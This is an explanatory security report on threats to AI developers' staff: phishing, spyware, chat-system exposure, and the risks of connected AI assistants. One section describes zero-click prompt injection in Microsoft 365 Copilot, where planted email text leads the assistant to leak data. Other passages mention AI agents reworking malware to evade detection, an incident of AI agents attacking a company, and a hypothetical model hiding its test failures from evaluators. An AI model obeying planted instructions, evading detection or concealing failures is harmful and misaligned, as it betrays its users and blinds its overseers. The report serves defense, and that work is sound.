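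Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organization that it did not name. The organization was almost certainly OpenAI, because both companies' reports give the same month, malware and attachment name, and OpenAI credits Proofpoint for its picture of the email. The reports should therefore count as one campaign, even though Proofpoint described the targets as American AI experts and OpenAI described them as its own staff. Proofpoint thought the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, but it could not confidently link them to a particular state objective.

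OpenAI's security systems blocked the emails before they reached corporate inboxes. The attackers also wrote to personal addresses, and OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) describes those attempts as unsuccessful too. But an employee can't count on her employer's filters to protect her personal email, so she may have to spot the next such message herself.

Engineers face an additional risk because they install so much of other people's code. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that a poisoned version of a common open-source library compromised two employees' devices. The attackers got into some of the internal code repositories those employees could open and copied a limited number of credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that they had taken customer data or compromised its intellectual property. But the affected repositories contained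 the certificates that prove OpenAI's apps are genuine, so the company had to replace them.

Other attackers have targeted AI developers' computers. *AISN 71 Cyberattacks and Datacenter Moratorium Bill*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reported a wave of attacks on the AI industry's software that put backdoors on developers' machines. Google attributed one of the largest attacks to hackers linked to North Korea. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who advertised discounted access to AI models and got customers to install fake coding tools, some of which posed as Anthropic's Claude Code. The tools stole the credentials on the customer's computer and kept sending new ones as the customer logged in again. These attacks don't require a rare exploit, unlike spyware for a current iPhone.

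### How an expensive exploit spreads

DarkSword is a kit that takes over an iPhone when its user opens a malicious page in Safari. It uses six flaws to get from the browser, through two barriers that isolate the browser from the rest of the phone, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Google disclosed the kit on March 18, 2026, in coordination with the security companies Lookout and iVerify. It worked on iOS 18.4 to 18.7, which ran on hundreds of millions of iPhones, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers discover zero-day DarkSword exploit chain in iOS 18* (2026).

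Google Threat Intelligence Group first saw DarkSword in November 2025, on a Snapchat-themed website aimed at people in Saudi Arabia. Later that month it saw the kit in Turkey, in activity linked to PARS Defense, a Turkish company that sells surveillance tools. Another PARS Defense customer used it in Malaysia in January. From at least December, a suspected Russian espionage group was planting it in Ukrainian websites, so visiting a site people already trusted could infect their phones.

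Google concluded that these groups had started from the same code and adapted it, so they did not each have to find six flaws. The attackers in the Ukrainian campaign could use the kit even though a comment in Russian suggests that they did not know whether the exploits still needed one of the settings.

The cost per victim falls quickly when attackers share and reuse exploits this way. Google did not publish a price for DarkSword, but suppose a similar kit costs $2.5 million, the top of the range that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues quoted for a single zero-day. If the kit infects 10,000 phones, the cost is $250 per phone.

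Using an exploit widely also makes it more likely that a researcher will capture it and Apple will fix the flaw. The exploit's owner therefore has a reason to save it for a few valuable targets while it is new, and much less reason to hold back once a fix is out. AI staff may be valuable enough to be targeted early, and can also be targeted later if they are slow to update.

### What an iPhone kept after its owner deleted Signal

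Forensic software can find messages in places the device's owner did not know about. 404 Media's *FBI Extracts Suspect's Deleted Signal Messages Saved in iPhone Notification Database* reports, citing people who heard the trial testimony, that the FBI recovered incoming Signal messages from a defendant's iPhone after the app had been deleted. When Signal shows a message in a notification, it passes the text to the phone's operating system. The iPhone had stored these texts in its notification database, where neither Signal's disappearing-message timer nor deleting the app removed them.

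The FBI got only incoming messages, according to a website by the defendant's supporters quoted in Privacy Guides' *Apple Releases Patch for the Signal Notification Issue* (2026). This limits what one phone can reveal, but each person's sent messages arrive on the other's phone, so investigators who seize both might be able to reconstruct the whole conversation.

On April 22, 2026, Apple released a fix for a bug that could cause devices to keep notifications marked for deletion (*About the security content of iOS 26.4.2 and iPadOS 26.4.2*, 2026). Apple's notice does not mention Signal or the FBI, but Signal publicly connected the fix to the case. Apple released the same fix for iOS 18 (*About the security content of iOS 18.7.8 and iPadOS 18.7.8*, 2026). 404 Media's *Apple Fixes Bug That Let FBI Extract Deleted Signal Messages* reports that, according to Apple, the update also removes notifications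 that phones had already kept.

The update cannot delete copies that investigators have already made. It is safer to set Signal to leave the sender's name and the message out of notifications, so that they contain no message text for the phone to store. Hiding notifications on the lock screen only protects against someone glancing at the phone. Signal's setting is slightly inconvenient because users have to open the app to see who wrote and what they want.

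### Did someone hack iPhones at AI companies?

iVerify (2025), which sells phone security software, announced on June 5 that it had found signs of zero-click attacks on iPhones in the United States and the European Union. The owners had links to political campaigns, media organizations, AI companies and governments. iVerify believed that attackers had targeted six phones and that two showed clear signs of successful exploitation. It did not name the AI companies. Its full technical report refers only to "tech companies," and Axios mentioned a single AI company.

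The claim rests mainly on crash logs, the files that a phone saves when a program fails. Between April 2024 and January 2025, iVerify analyzed logs from nearly 50,000 devices. A tiny share of the logs recorded crashes in the part of iOS that handles iMessage traffic while it was processing a "nickname update," which delivers a contact's new name or photo. iVerify's technical report, *What's in a (Nick)name*, traced the probable cause to one task changing data while another was still reading it. An attacker who sent many updates in quick succession might have been able to use the error as one step in taking over the phone. Apple fixed the flaw in iOS 18.3.

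iVerify had some further evidence. About 20 seconds after one phone crashed, something modified its folders for message attachments, which investigators later found empty. Known spyware has erased its traces in a similar way. A senior EU official whose phone had crashed received a warning from Apple about a month later that attackers might be targeting the official. The victims had also attracted China's interest before, iVerify said, but it did not have enough evidence to say who was responsible.

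Apple accepted that the bug existed but denied that anyone had used it in an attack. Ivan Krstić, its head of security engineering, said in a statement to Axios (*Researchers uncover possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S.*) that Apple's data from iPhones pointed to a conventional software bug and that iVerify had not provided meaningful technical evidence for its claims. Apple can observe far more iPhones than iVerify can, but the statement included no figures that outsiders could check. Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer, since iVerify sells spyware detection and Apple sells the phones.

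iVerify's technical report is more cautious than its announcement. It expresses "moderate confidence" that attackers compromised at least one device, and acknowledges that the user might have emptied the folders by deleting messages in bulk. It states that the folders changed 20 seconds after a crash on two occasions, but its timeline includes only one such crash. The second round of changes came 80 days later, a day before the phone recorded sending an urgent crash report. In iVerify's own tests, a nickname update got through only if the sender and recipient had already been in contact. That would make the flaw harder to use against a stranger, unless an attacker found a way around the restriction.

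iVerify's figures for the crashes' share of all logs are also inconsistent: less than 0.001 percent in the report's text, 0.0016 percent in a table and 0.0001 percent in the announcement. If the four phones that it linked to the nickname flaw crashed once each, the table's figure implies about 250,000 logs, or five for each phone in the sample, while the announcement's figure implies four million, or 80 for each phone. In any case, rarity is weak evidence of an attack, because an obscure bug also causes few crashes.

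These crashes would be stronger evidence if they occurred only on the phones of likely targets, but how much stronger depends on how many of iVerify's customers count as likely targets. If 10 percent do, the chance that four unrelated crashes would all hit their phones is 0.1^4, or one in 10,000. If half do, the chance is about 6 percent. iVerify said that most of its users were rank-and-file people, but it included employees of technology companies and government agencies in that group, and it described the victims as coming from the same kinds of organization. Unless iVerify decided who counted as a likely target before it looked at the crashes, outsiders can't tell which calculation is closer to the truth.

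There may also be an innocent reason why prominent people's phones would crash more. A campaign official probably messages many more people than the average customer, so her phone may process more nickname updates close together. Apple's warning to the EU official suggests that Apple thought somebody was targeting the official, but it doesn't suggest that they used this flaw.

The crashes were a good reason to examine these phones, but they don't prove that anyone attacked AI staff through iMessage. To prove that, researchers would need to recover the exploit or the spyware, as Google did with DarkSword. Crash logs from a security company's customers also can't show how common such attacks are, because a successful attack may not crash the phone, and both GHOSTBLADE and GHOSTKNIFE, another program that attackers installed with DarkSword, delete crash logs.

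### Why most alarms may be false

Even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms if few phones are infected. Suppose an AI developer tests 5,000 phones, two of which have spyware. The test catches both, and wrongly flags one healthy phone in every 1,000. The expected results are:

- true alarms: 2
- false alarms: 4,998 × 0.001 ≈ 5
- chance that a flagged phone is infected: 2 ÷ (2 + 5) ≈ 29 percent

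The security team should therefore investigate further before telling any of the seven people that spies have hacked them. A second test with the same accuracy would cut the expected number of false alarms from five to 0.005 if its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's. But it wouldn't rule out a false alarm caused by an unusual app that triggers both tests.

Frequent testing brings more false alarms. If the company runs the first test every week and the test's errors are independent, the company will have to investigate about 260 healthy phones a year. Assuming that the test catches every infection is also optimistic, because some spyware deletes its traces. If the test catches only half of infections, the company can expect about six alarms, only one of them true, and one infected employee will wrongly believe that her phone is safe.

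In iVerify's data, six phones out of 50,000 were suspect, or about one in 8,300. A method that wrongly flags phones at that rate would flag about six of the 50,000 even if none had been attacked.

### Has AI made these attacks cheaper?

Finding exploitable flaws used to require scarce experts, but AI systems can now do some of the work. Anthropic describes a group, probably based in Changsha, China, that used Anthropic's model Claude to look for flaws in network appliances, such as those that control access to a company's systems. Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates. The AI workflow examined the appliances' software, proposed possible flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested it on copies in a lab. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

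This is a big change from 2024. OpenAI found that the group that had emailed its employees was using ChatGPT to ask about known vulnerabilities and get help with scripts. It concluded that the group could have gotten the same help from public sources. However, each company was describing misuse of its own product, and Anthropic wrote that it had chosen the most notable cases rather than typical ones.

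It is much less clear that AI has made phones cheaper to break into. The dozen findings were only possible zero-days, and they were in appliances, not phones. An attack on an iPhone may need several flaws that work together, as DarkSword did, and Google's account of DarkSword doesn't indicate that AI found the flaws it exploited. Laptops may be a more immediate concern. The Changsha group also found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a major product that companies install to detect intrusions, and confirmed them in its lab. Such products run on the computers they protect, so a flaw in one could help an attacker avoid detection or even break in.

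AI has more clearly made exploits easier to use. Anthropic found DarkSword in the toolkit of another group, whose activity matches public reports about the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard. The group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products could not detect it. It also compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, and prepared pages to deliver malware to guests' Windows, Android and iOS devices. The targets were mainly connected to governments and defense, especially in Ukraine. An attacker could use the same method against an AI researcher who connects to hotel Wi-Fi at a conference.

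### What each protection stops

Prompt updates would probably have stopped every DarkSword attack that Google observed. Attackers used three of the six flaws before Apple fixed them, but the last two steps relied on flaws that, according to Google, they exploited only after Apple had released fixes in iOS 18.7.2 and 26.1. A phone running either version would have blocked the attack before it reached the kernel. In March 2026, the Russian group was still using a version of DarkSword that worked only up to iOS 18.6, which Apple had replaced the previous September. Updates can't stop an attack that uses only unknown flaws, and someone may have used DarkSword unnoticed before the fixes existed.

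It can be safer to wait before installing the newest version of an open-source package, because it may contain malware. After an earlier attack of this kind, OpenAI began configuring its developers' software to reject packages until they had been public for a minimum time, which gives others a chance to spot malware. It was introducing the settings in phases, and the two devices compromised in May did not have them yet. A company can't delay every update, though, because some fix flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

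Lockdown Mode, an optional setting on Apple devices, turns off features that attackers often exploit. It blocks most types of message attachment and disables some web technologies, including the component that speeds up JavaScript by compiling it while a page is running. Both browser flaws that DarkSword used were in that component or closely tied to it, which helps explain why Google recommended Lockdown Mode for people who could not update. When the setting is on, some websites load slowly or don't work properly, and colleagues can't send every kind of file. Users can exempt a website, but they lose some of the protection there.

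Lockdown Mode blocks some ways into a device, but not all. iVerify's chief operating officer told Axios that it probably could have prevented the suspected nickname attacks, but according to the company's technical report, researchers could not verify whether it had any effect on the flaw. Lockdown Mode also would not stop a developer from installing a poisoned package, or a user from giving away the codes that let an attacker take over her account.

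Memory protection makes even undiscovered flaws harder to exploit. Many attacks make a program use the wrong part of the phone's memory. iPhones add a cryptographic signature to some memory addresses, and a program that tries to use an address with an invalid signature normally crashes. The iPhone 17 models, released in September 2025, also tag blocks of memory and check that each access has the right tag. Such crashes are one reason investigators find crash logs useful.

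DarkSword's developers got past the signatures by exploiting a separate flaw. They also wrote the entire kit in JavaScript, which let them avoid the protection that stops iPhones from running unapproved programs. Newer protections probably make attacks harder, but staff with older phones don't get all of them, and even the newer protections can't stop attacks that exploit software flaws unrelated to memory.

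Restarting a phone removes spyware that exists only in its working memory, so the attacker has to infect the phone again. It also helps against forensic software, because most of the phone's data stays encrypted with keys that depend on the passcode until the owner enters it. Someone who expects to hand over her phone or leave it unattended is therefore better off switching it off than locking it. This encryption doesn't help if the passcode is easy to guess or she has to reveal it.

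Restarting a phone cannot protect data that an attacker has already taken from it. GHOSTBLADE does not run continuously, so it may have copied a victim's messages and stopped before she restarts her phone in the morning.

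## What do workplace chat systems and AI assistants expose?

A workplace chat service's servers hold a readable copy of nearly everything staff write there, so an intruder can get a company's internal messages without infecting anyone's phone or laptop. A stolen login gives access to some of these messages, and an administrator's login or an app connected to the system may give access to all of them.

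### Who holds the keys

Slack, a workplace chat service owned by Salesforce, publicly documents in some detail who can read what. By default, it encrypts customers' data in transit and at rest. Encryption at rest scrambles the data on the servers' disks, so someone who steals a disk can't read it. But Slack's own software decrypts the data whenever a member opens a channel.

Large customers can pay for Enterprise Key Management, which keeps a master key in the customer's own account at Amazon Web Services (AWS). It works roughly like this:

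1. Slack gets a "data key" from AWS and encrypts some messages with it.
2. AWS encrypts the data key with the master key, which never leaves the customer's account.
3. When a member opens the channel, Slack asks AWS to unlock the data key, and then decrypts the messages.

The customer can see how Slack uses the key and can cut off Slack's access to particular data. But as AWS explains, the customer grants Slack permission to use the master key for decryption, so Slack's servers still handle readable text and the encryption is not end-to-end. Someone who has stolen an employee's login sees the same messages with or without this option. Slack considered end-to-end encryption but decided against it because it would have affected performance and made some features unavailable.

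Customer-held keys also leave out a lot of metadata. Slack says it may encrypt channel names, topics, membership and file names with its own keys instead. A channel called "weights-theft-investigation" therefore reveals a lot even if every message stays secret. A dull name reveals less and takes no extra effort.

| | End-to-end encrypted messenger | Hosted workplace chat |
|---|---|---|
| Who can decrypt messages | Devices on the participants' accounts | The provider's servers, even with customer-held keys |
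| Where search runs | On each user's device | On the provider's servers, using an index of the messages |
| What an administrator can export | Nothing from the service | On some plans, every channel and direct message |
| What one stolen login opens | That person's chats, often with limited history | Everything that person can open, often going back years |

### Search, exports and connected apps

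Search is probably the feature that helps an intruder most. Slack indexes its customers' messages, so an intruder with an ordinary employee's login can quickly search years of open channels for a project name or the word "password".

Administrators can export messages that they can't find through search. According to Slack, owners and administrators on every plan can export public channels. On the two cheaper plans, an owner must apply to Slack each time to export private channels and direct messages, and must show valid legal process, the members' consent, or a legal right or duty to export. On the Business+ and Enterprise plans, an owner can apply for a tool that exports all of these directly. The Enterprise version can also export all of a chosen person's conversations. The owner is responsible for checking that the law and the company's employment agreements allow it. Exports include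 conversations with Slackbot, Slack's built-in bot, according to Slack's *Export your workspace data*.

Companies have good reasons to want these tools, such as investigating harassment or obeying a court order. But a "private" work channel hides a researcher's messages only from colleagues, and her employer can still read them.

An ordinary app connected to Slack can read only the channels it has access to, according to Salesforce's *Use Discovery and Audit Logs APIs*. Enterprise customers can also connect apps through the Discovery API, which covers the whole organization. An owner must request this API before anyone can use it. Archiving apps that use it can by default copy all public channels, private channels and direct messages, according to Salesforce's *Use the Discovery API for Data Security Integrations*. They store the copies in another company's data warehouse. Apps that look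 for leaks of confidential information can also change or remove messages. An archive deserves at least as much protection as the chat system, because anyone who breaks into it can read the copied messages without access to Slack.

Channels shared with another company need particular care, and an AI developer might well share one with a cloud provider or an outside evaluator. Each company's retention settings apply only to messages from its own members. The partner's archiving app can also copy what the developer's staff post, so the partner may still have a message after an engineer deletes it.

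### The OpenAI forum breach

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company houses and builds its AI. The fullest account is *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Star.

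OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not consider the breach a threat to national security, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no ties to a foreign state. They did not report it to the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The public found out in July 2024, about fifteen months later.

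Some employees took the news as a sign that China or another adversary could steal technology that might one day endanger national security, and they questioned how seriously OpenAI treated security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. He said that the company cited a leak of other information, but that the real reason was political. OpenAI's spokesperson said his security concerns had not led to his departure.

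Neither of the executives' two reasons for silence addresses what the hacker took. Whether customer data was stolen is a sensible test for warning customers, but it doesn't measure the value of design details to a rival. A private individual can sell or publish what he steals, and a company can easily be wrong about who he is, which the FBI might have been able to check. In the executives' defense, the stolen details may have been worth little. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told the Times in 2024 that theft of her company's latest technology would probably not do great harm to society.

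The account rests on two unnamed people. Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, repeated it a day later but did not confirm it independently. Neither article explains how the hacker got in, how many discussions he read or whether anyone used them. If the two people were right, the case proves that chat is a target in its own right. A company could guard its weights perfectly and still lose its design ideas from a forum where staff discuss them.

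### Assistants that can read everything

Many companies now connect an AI assistant to their chat, email, documents and code. When an employee asks a question, the assistant searches those sources, copies the relevant passages into the model's input, and uses them to write an answer, which can include anything the search has access to.

If a company gives its AI assistant one account with access to every repository, the assistant can reveal restricted information to employees without any attack. For example, an employee who works on data might ask why recent training runs have become cheaper, and the assistant might explain the training recipe, which she doesn't have permission to open. She may not realize that the information is restricted. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warned that coding assistants and research tools could expose information this way, and reported that security staff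 at leading AI companies were increasingly concerned about it.

The obvious fix is to let the assistant search only what the person asking could already open. This helps a lot, but old mistakes in permissions become more serious once an assistant can search the files. A design document that all staff could open may have been safe for years because nobody knew where to look, but the assistant can find it for any employee who asks about the topic.

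The fix also fails if the company has trained a model on the documents, because the model's weights don't record who may read which document. RAND's second insight security level (ISL2), one of five sets of measures matched to the five classes of attacker, calls for a review before any such training. It also calls for keeping the model inside the documents' security boundary. If the documents come from two restricted projects, the company would probably have to limit the model to people with access to both.

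Someone who gets into an AI assistant account can also reach everything connected to it. In July 2026, security researchers at Hacktron exploited a flaw in Discourse, the third-party software behind OpenAI's public community forum (a different forum from the one breached in 2023). They obtained login tokens for the forum's users. The tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees, according to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*.

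The researchers could read files in a private code repository through one employee's ChatGPT account. People familiar with OpenAI's systems described the repository as a large store of algorithmic secrets that probably doesn't contain model weights. The researchers proposed a harmless change to a documentation file to prove they had access, then stopped. OpenAI found "limited reads" of private data about the repository and of code changes. Hacktron's founder also claimed to have reached connected services such as Slack and Outlook, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Hack*, but Mint's report mentions only the code.

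Discourse fixed its flaw on July 25, the day it learned of the problem. OpenAI revoked the affected tokens and limited what forum tokens could do. That limit was the more important repair, because a login for a public forum should never have given access to private code.

Better encryption of stored data would not have stopped the researchers, because an assistant has to decrypt data to answer questions about it, and it will do so for anyone holding a valid token. OpenAI offers business customers the same kind of customer-held master key as Slack does, but that key does not prevent this.

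The researchers were experts using a version of Anthropic's Claude available only to approved security professionals. The security firm ThreatDown found criminals selling access to such accounts for as little as $800, within the $1,000 budget of RAND's weakest class of attacker.

### Text that gives the assistant orders

An AI assistant's language model receives an employee's request and the documents it has found as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions. An outsider can exploit this by planting instructions in an email or a document. If the assistant reads them, it may send the outsider confidential information that the employee can open.

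On December 3, 2026, researchers at Cato AI Labs published three such flaws, which they named ReLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's email and files. An attacker only had to send an employee an email. The employee did not have to open it, click a link or approve anything, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The attack began when Copilot processed the email while answering a normal request from the employee, so employees who never used Copilot were presumably safe. Microsoft's protections against planted instructions did not stop the attack.

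Microsoft patched one flaw on September 17 and the other two on November 11 and 15, before Cato published. Cato knew of no affected customers. That is only mildly reassuring, since such a theft may look like normal assistant activity in the company's systems.

Varonis, another security company, found a flaw called SearchLeak that could expose a victim's mailbox and stored files through Copilot Enterprise if the victim clicked a malicious link. Microsoft fixed it without customers having to do anything, according to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*.

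The patches probably don't end the risk of similar leaks. Members of the Cato team had found a similar Copilot flaw, EchoLeak, more than a year before ReLeak, and they wrote that Microsoft had made too little progress since. Each of the three ReLeak flaws let data out in a different way, and each new capability an assistant gains may add another. This kind of leak requires an assistant that can read text from outsiders, reach confidential data and send information out. A company can prevent it on its most sensitive projects by removing any one of these abilities. For example, an assistant that works on training code might have no access to email or the internet.

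### Dividing the information

In each of these cases, the damage depends on how much one account can open. Compartmentalization reduces that amount. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the central principle for protecting insights, and they tighten it from one level to the next. Their Dr. Chen, who works on data, wants to know how a training recipe's efficiency depends on the data. She gets her answer differently at each level:

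| Level | How the company separates information | What happens to Dr. Chen's question |
|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it; managers enforce this by habit | Her manager asks the other team's lead, who sends a summary without the recipe |
| ISL3 | Named compartments with codewords, lists of authorized people, and software that enforces the lists and logs transfers | An authorized researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques; the first transfer between the two compartments triggers an alert |
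| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, and separate key systems where feasible | Two authorized people approve the transfer; her copy carries a hidden mark that identifies her, and software tracks documents she derives from it |

At ISL2, a thief with Dr. Chen's password gets her own team's files and whatever others have sent her. But the separation depends on people's judgment, and a colleague in a hurry can still paste the recipe into a chat. At ISL3, the system opens a compartment only to people on its list, so someone must review the lists regularly to keep them accurate. At ISL4, even a thief who fully controls every server in Dr. Chen's compartment gets nothing from the other one beyond the summaries she received, because the servers don't have the keys.

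ISL4 calls for companies to minimize or eliminate resources shared across compartments. An ordinary hosted chat system is a poor fit because its search index, its archiving app and any assistant connected to it are all shared in this way. Customer-held keys don't solve the problem if one chat server can use all of them. A company would probably need a separate chat system for each of its most sensitive compartments. ISL4 also rules out AI coding assistants that run on someone else's servers.

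Even the milder levels can greatly reduce the risk of exposure. If each employee has a 1 percent chance per year of losing control of an account, then under the formula for group chats, a recipe that 1,000 people can open is almost certain to be exposed within the year. If only 20 people can open it, the chance is about 18 percent.

### What compartments hide from safety staff

A compartment keeps information from thieves, but also from colleagues who are supposed to notice when something is wrong. For example, a training team might change how it rewards a model for passing tests, while evaluators in another compartment see that the model has begun to hide its failures. Either team might recognize the problem if it knew what the other knew. But the evaluators can't ask for the training notes, because they don't know that anything changed and the codeword is deliberately meaningless. A manager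 could also use a compartment to hide an embarrassing result.

This risk is greatest where secrecy seems easiest to justify. As an example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest a boundary between general techniques and those specific to potentially dangerous capabilities. Safety staff have the strongest reason to examine the techniques specific to dangerous capabilities.

Compartments slow research too. Without them, Dr. Chen gets her answer as soon as a colleague replies. At ISL3, somebody has to stop work to write her a summary, which answers only the question she thought to ask. A surprising detail in the full recipe might have given her a better idea. The experts whom RAND consulted disagreed sharply about measures that greatly reduce productivity. Most on both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would slow work, but they disagreed about whether the added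 security was worth the lost productivity.

One possible response is to appoint a few named safety reviewers who can open every compartment. They could connect the training change with the hidden failures, and managers would find it harder to bury a result. But each reviewer also gives attackers another account to steal. Adding five reviewers to the 20 people who can open the recipe raises the yearly chance of exposure from 18 to about 22 percent, which seems acceptable. It is more serious that a single stolen reviewer account opens every compartment. If each account has a 1 percent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least one of the five is about 5 percent. Spies who learn who the reviewers are will concentrate on them, and if that raises the risk to 5 percent per account, the chance of losing at least one rises to about 23 percent.

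Temporary access would remove much of this danger. ISL3 already calls for administrators to receive special privileges for a short time and a stated reason, with a record of what they did. A company could treat safety reviewers the same way, so that a thief who takes over a reviewer's account finds one or two compartments open instead of all of them. Reviewers should be able to open a compartment without its manager's consent, or the manager could still hide things from them. This arrangement conflicts with ISL5, which bars staff in the most sensitive compartments from holding access to others. A company at that level would have to make an exception for reviewers or accept that nobody below its leadership can see into all the compartments.

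Another reply is to separate information about methods from information about hazards. Evaluators rarely need the full training method, but they need to know that the training rewards changed and that the model behaved oddly afterward. A company could require every compartment to report such facts to all safety staff. But the people who write the reports would decide what counts as a hazard, so reviewers would have to compare some reports with the original records.

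Outsiders can do part of this work. After OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, work in its offices for six days with an employee of Redwood Research, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. A short visit adds little lasting risk of theft, but these visitors arrived after the attack and could report only on what OpenAI let them see.

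For most AI developers, the best compromise is probably ISL3 for methods, wide internal reporting of hazards, and a few reviewers with temporary access. The reviewers also need written rules about whom they may tell. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for handling sensitive information outside its procedures. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that the case involved work with an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and that at least two of the researchers worked on safety and alignment. Whatever happened in that case, a reviewer who is unsure whether she may discuss a problem with an outside evaluator is likely to keep quiet.

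## How do threat models for consumer tools differ from those for high-value targets?

An employee who thinks workplace chat exposes too much may turn to the messaging app she uses with friends. Consumer apps have to suit hundreds of millions of people, most of whom spies will never target individually. A high-value target has information that justifies an attack designed for her, and some features that serve most users well make her easier to attack.

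| | Ordinary user of a consumer tool | High-value target |
|---|---|---|
| Likely attacker | Criminals who try the same trick on thousands of people | A criminal group, industrial spy or intelligence service that has chosen her |
| Budget per victim | Cents or a few dollars | Thousands of dollars or more |
| Persistence | Gives up after a failure and tries someone else | Comes back by another route, for months if necessary |
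| Tolerance for inconvenience | Low, because a tool that annoys people loses them | Higher, especially if her employer pays for the lost time |
| Account recovery | Fast and remote | Slow, with someone checking who she is |
| Trust in contacts | A message from a friend's account is probably from the friend | An unusual request needs checking through another channel |
| Harm when one account falls | Mostly to the user | Also to her colleagues, her employer and possibly the public |

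RAND's budget for each class of attacker covers a whole operation, so the amount available per victim depends on the number of victims. An OC1 attacker who spends $1,000 on messages to 10,000 people has ten cents for each. An OC3 group that spends $1 million on 20 employees of one AI developer has $50,000 for each, which is enough to study an employee's habits and colleagues for weeks before writing to her.

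*Iranian hackers use CHOSEN BRICK data-stealing malware to spy on dissidents* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how Iranian state hackers have patiently targeted dissidents, activists and journalists in Britain, the United States and the Netherlands. They pose as an acquaintance or technical support and build trust before sending a malicious file. They often try the target's work computer first. If that fails or looks too risky, they persuade the target to open the file on a personal computer, where the employer's security software can't interfere. They control each infected computer through a separate Telegram account, so investigators who find one victim can't trace the others. The three intelligence agencies that exposed the campaign did not mention AI staff, but someone trying to steal a training recipe could work the same way.

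How much inconvenience is reasonable depends on what an attacker could take. Suppose a precaution takes an employee ten minutes per working day, about 37 hours a year, and her time is worth $100 an hour. If it cuts her yearly chance of a compromise by half a percentage point, it is worth the money only if a compromise would do more than $740,000 of damage ($3,700 ÷ 0.005). Few people's private accounts are worth that much. The training recipe in RAND's story about Dr. Chen would save a rival hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs. But the company would suffer most of the loss, while the employee gives up the ten minutes, so the company should expect her to skip the precaution unless it sets aside time for it in her working day.

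### How convenient features help an attacker

A consumer service has to let people back into their accounts after they lose a phone. Suppose that each year 3 percent of users lose a phone, and attackers try to get into 0.1 percent of accounts through the recovery process. A service with a million users would then receive 30,000 honest requests and 1,000 fraudulent ones. A stricter process that permanently locked out one in ten people who had lost a phone would hurt 3,000 people to stop at most 1,000 attacks, so the service is right to keep recovery easy.

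A researcher who faces a 30 percent chance of such an attack each year is in the opposite position, because she is ten times as likely to be attacked as to lose her phone. Strict recovery also takes little of her time. If she has a 3 percent chance each year of losing her phone, and would then go two working days without her account while someone checks her identity, she loses about half an hour of work a year on average.

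Apps that find people by phone number let users connect without exchanging usernames, but they also let a stranger who has someone's number write to her. Lupa.cz's *Hackeři jdou po uživatelích Signalu, varuje NÚKIB* relays a warning from the Czech cybersecurity agency, which found that attackers get a victim's number and assume that she uses Signal. The agency advised people with sensitive conversations to limit who can find their account by number. An ordinary user who did this would miss messages from old friends. A high-value target may prefer that, although limiting who can find her won't protect her from an attacker who has taken over the account of someone she already talks to.

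Most people are better off keeping a cloud backup of their messages, since they are much more likely to lose their phone than to be targeted by a spy. High-value targets' old messages may be more useful to a spy than to them, and they have to protect the backup and its recovery key for as long as the backup exists. Unless they have a duty to keep the messages, they may be better off without a backup, even though losing the phone would then mean losing the messages.

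Linked devices let people type on a full keyboard, which is useful every day. But each one is another place where malware could read a high-value target's chats, and a long list of linked devices makes an intruder's device harder to notice. If she links nothing, any device on the list must be an intruder's, and the list is almost as easy to check if she links only a company laptop.

Many online services also let users connect other apps to their accounts with a click. The FBI has warned that attackers use this feature against prominent people, their families and their acquaintances, according to SC Media's *FBI warns of sophisticated phishing attacks targeting high-profile individuals*. The attackers pose as officials, journalists or public figures and ask the victim to review a draft article, which she can open only by granting an app access to her Microsoft or Google account. Because she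 logs in herself, her password and second factor don't stop the attack. Changing her password afterward doesn't end the attackers' access; she has to revoke the app's permission in her account settings. AI researchers get plenty of genuine requests to comment on drafts. Their employer can block unapproved apps on work accounts, but staff have to recognize the trick themselves on their private accounts.

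### What does CISA advise, and why?

The US government issued its best-known advice for people in the right-hand column of the table in response to break-ins at phone companies. News emerged in October 2024 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into as many as eight American carriers, including AT&T, Verizon and Lumen, according to MeriTalk. They stole customers' call records and gained access to the private communications of a small number of targeted people. In December, CISA confirmed that the hackers were not yet fully out of the networks.

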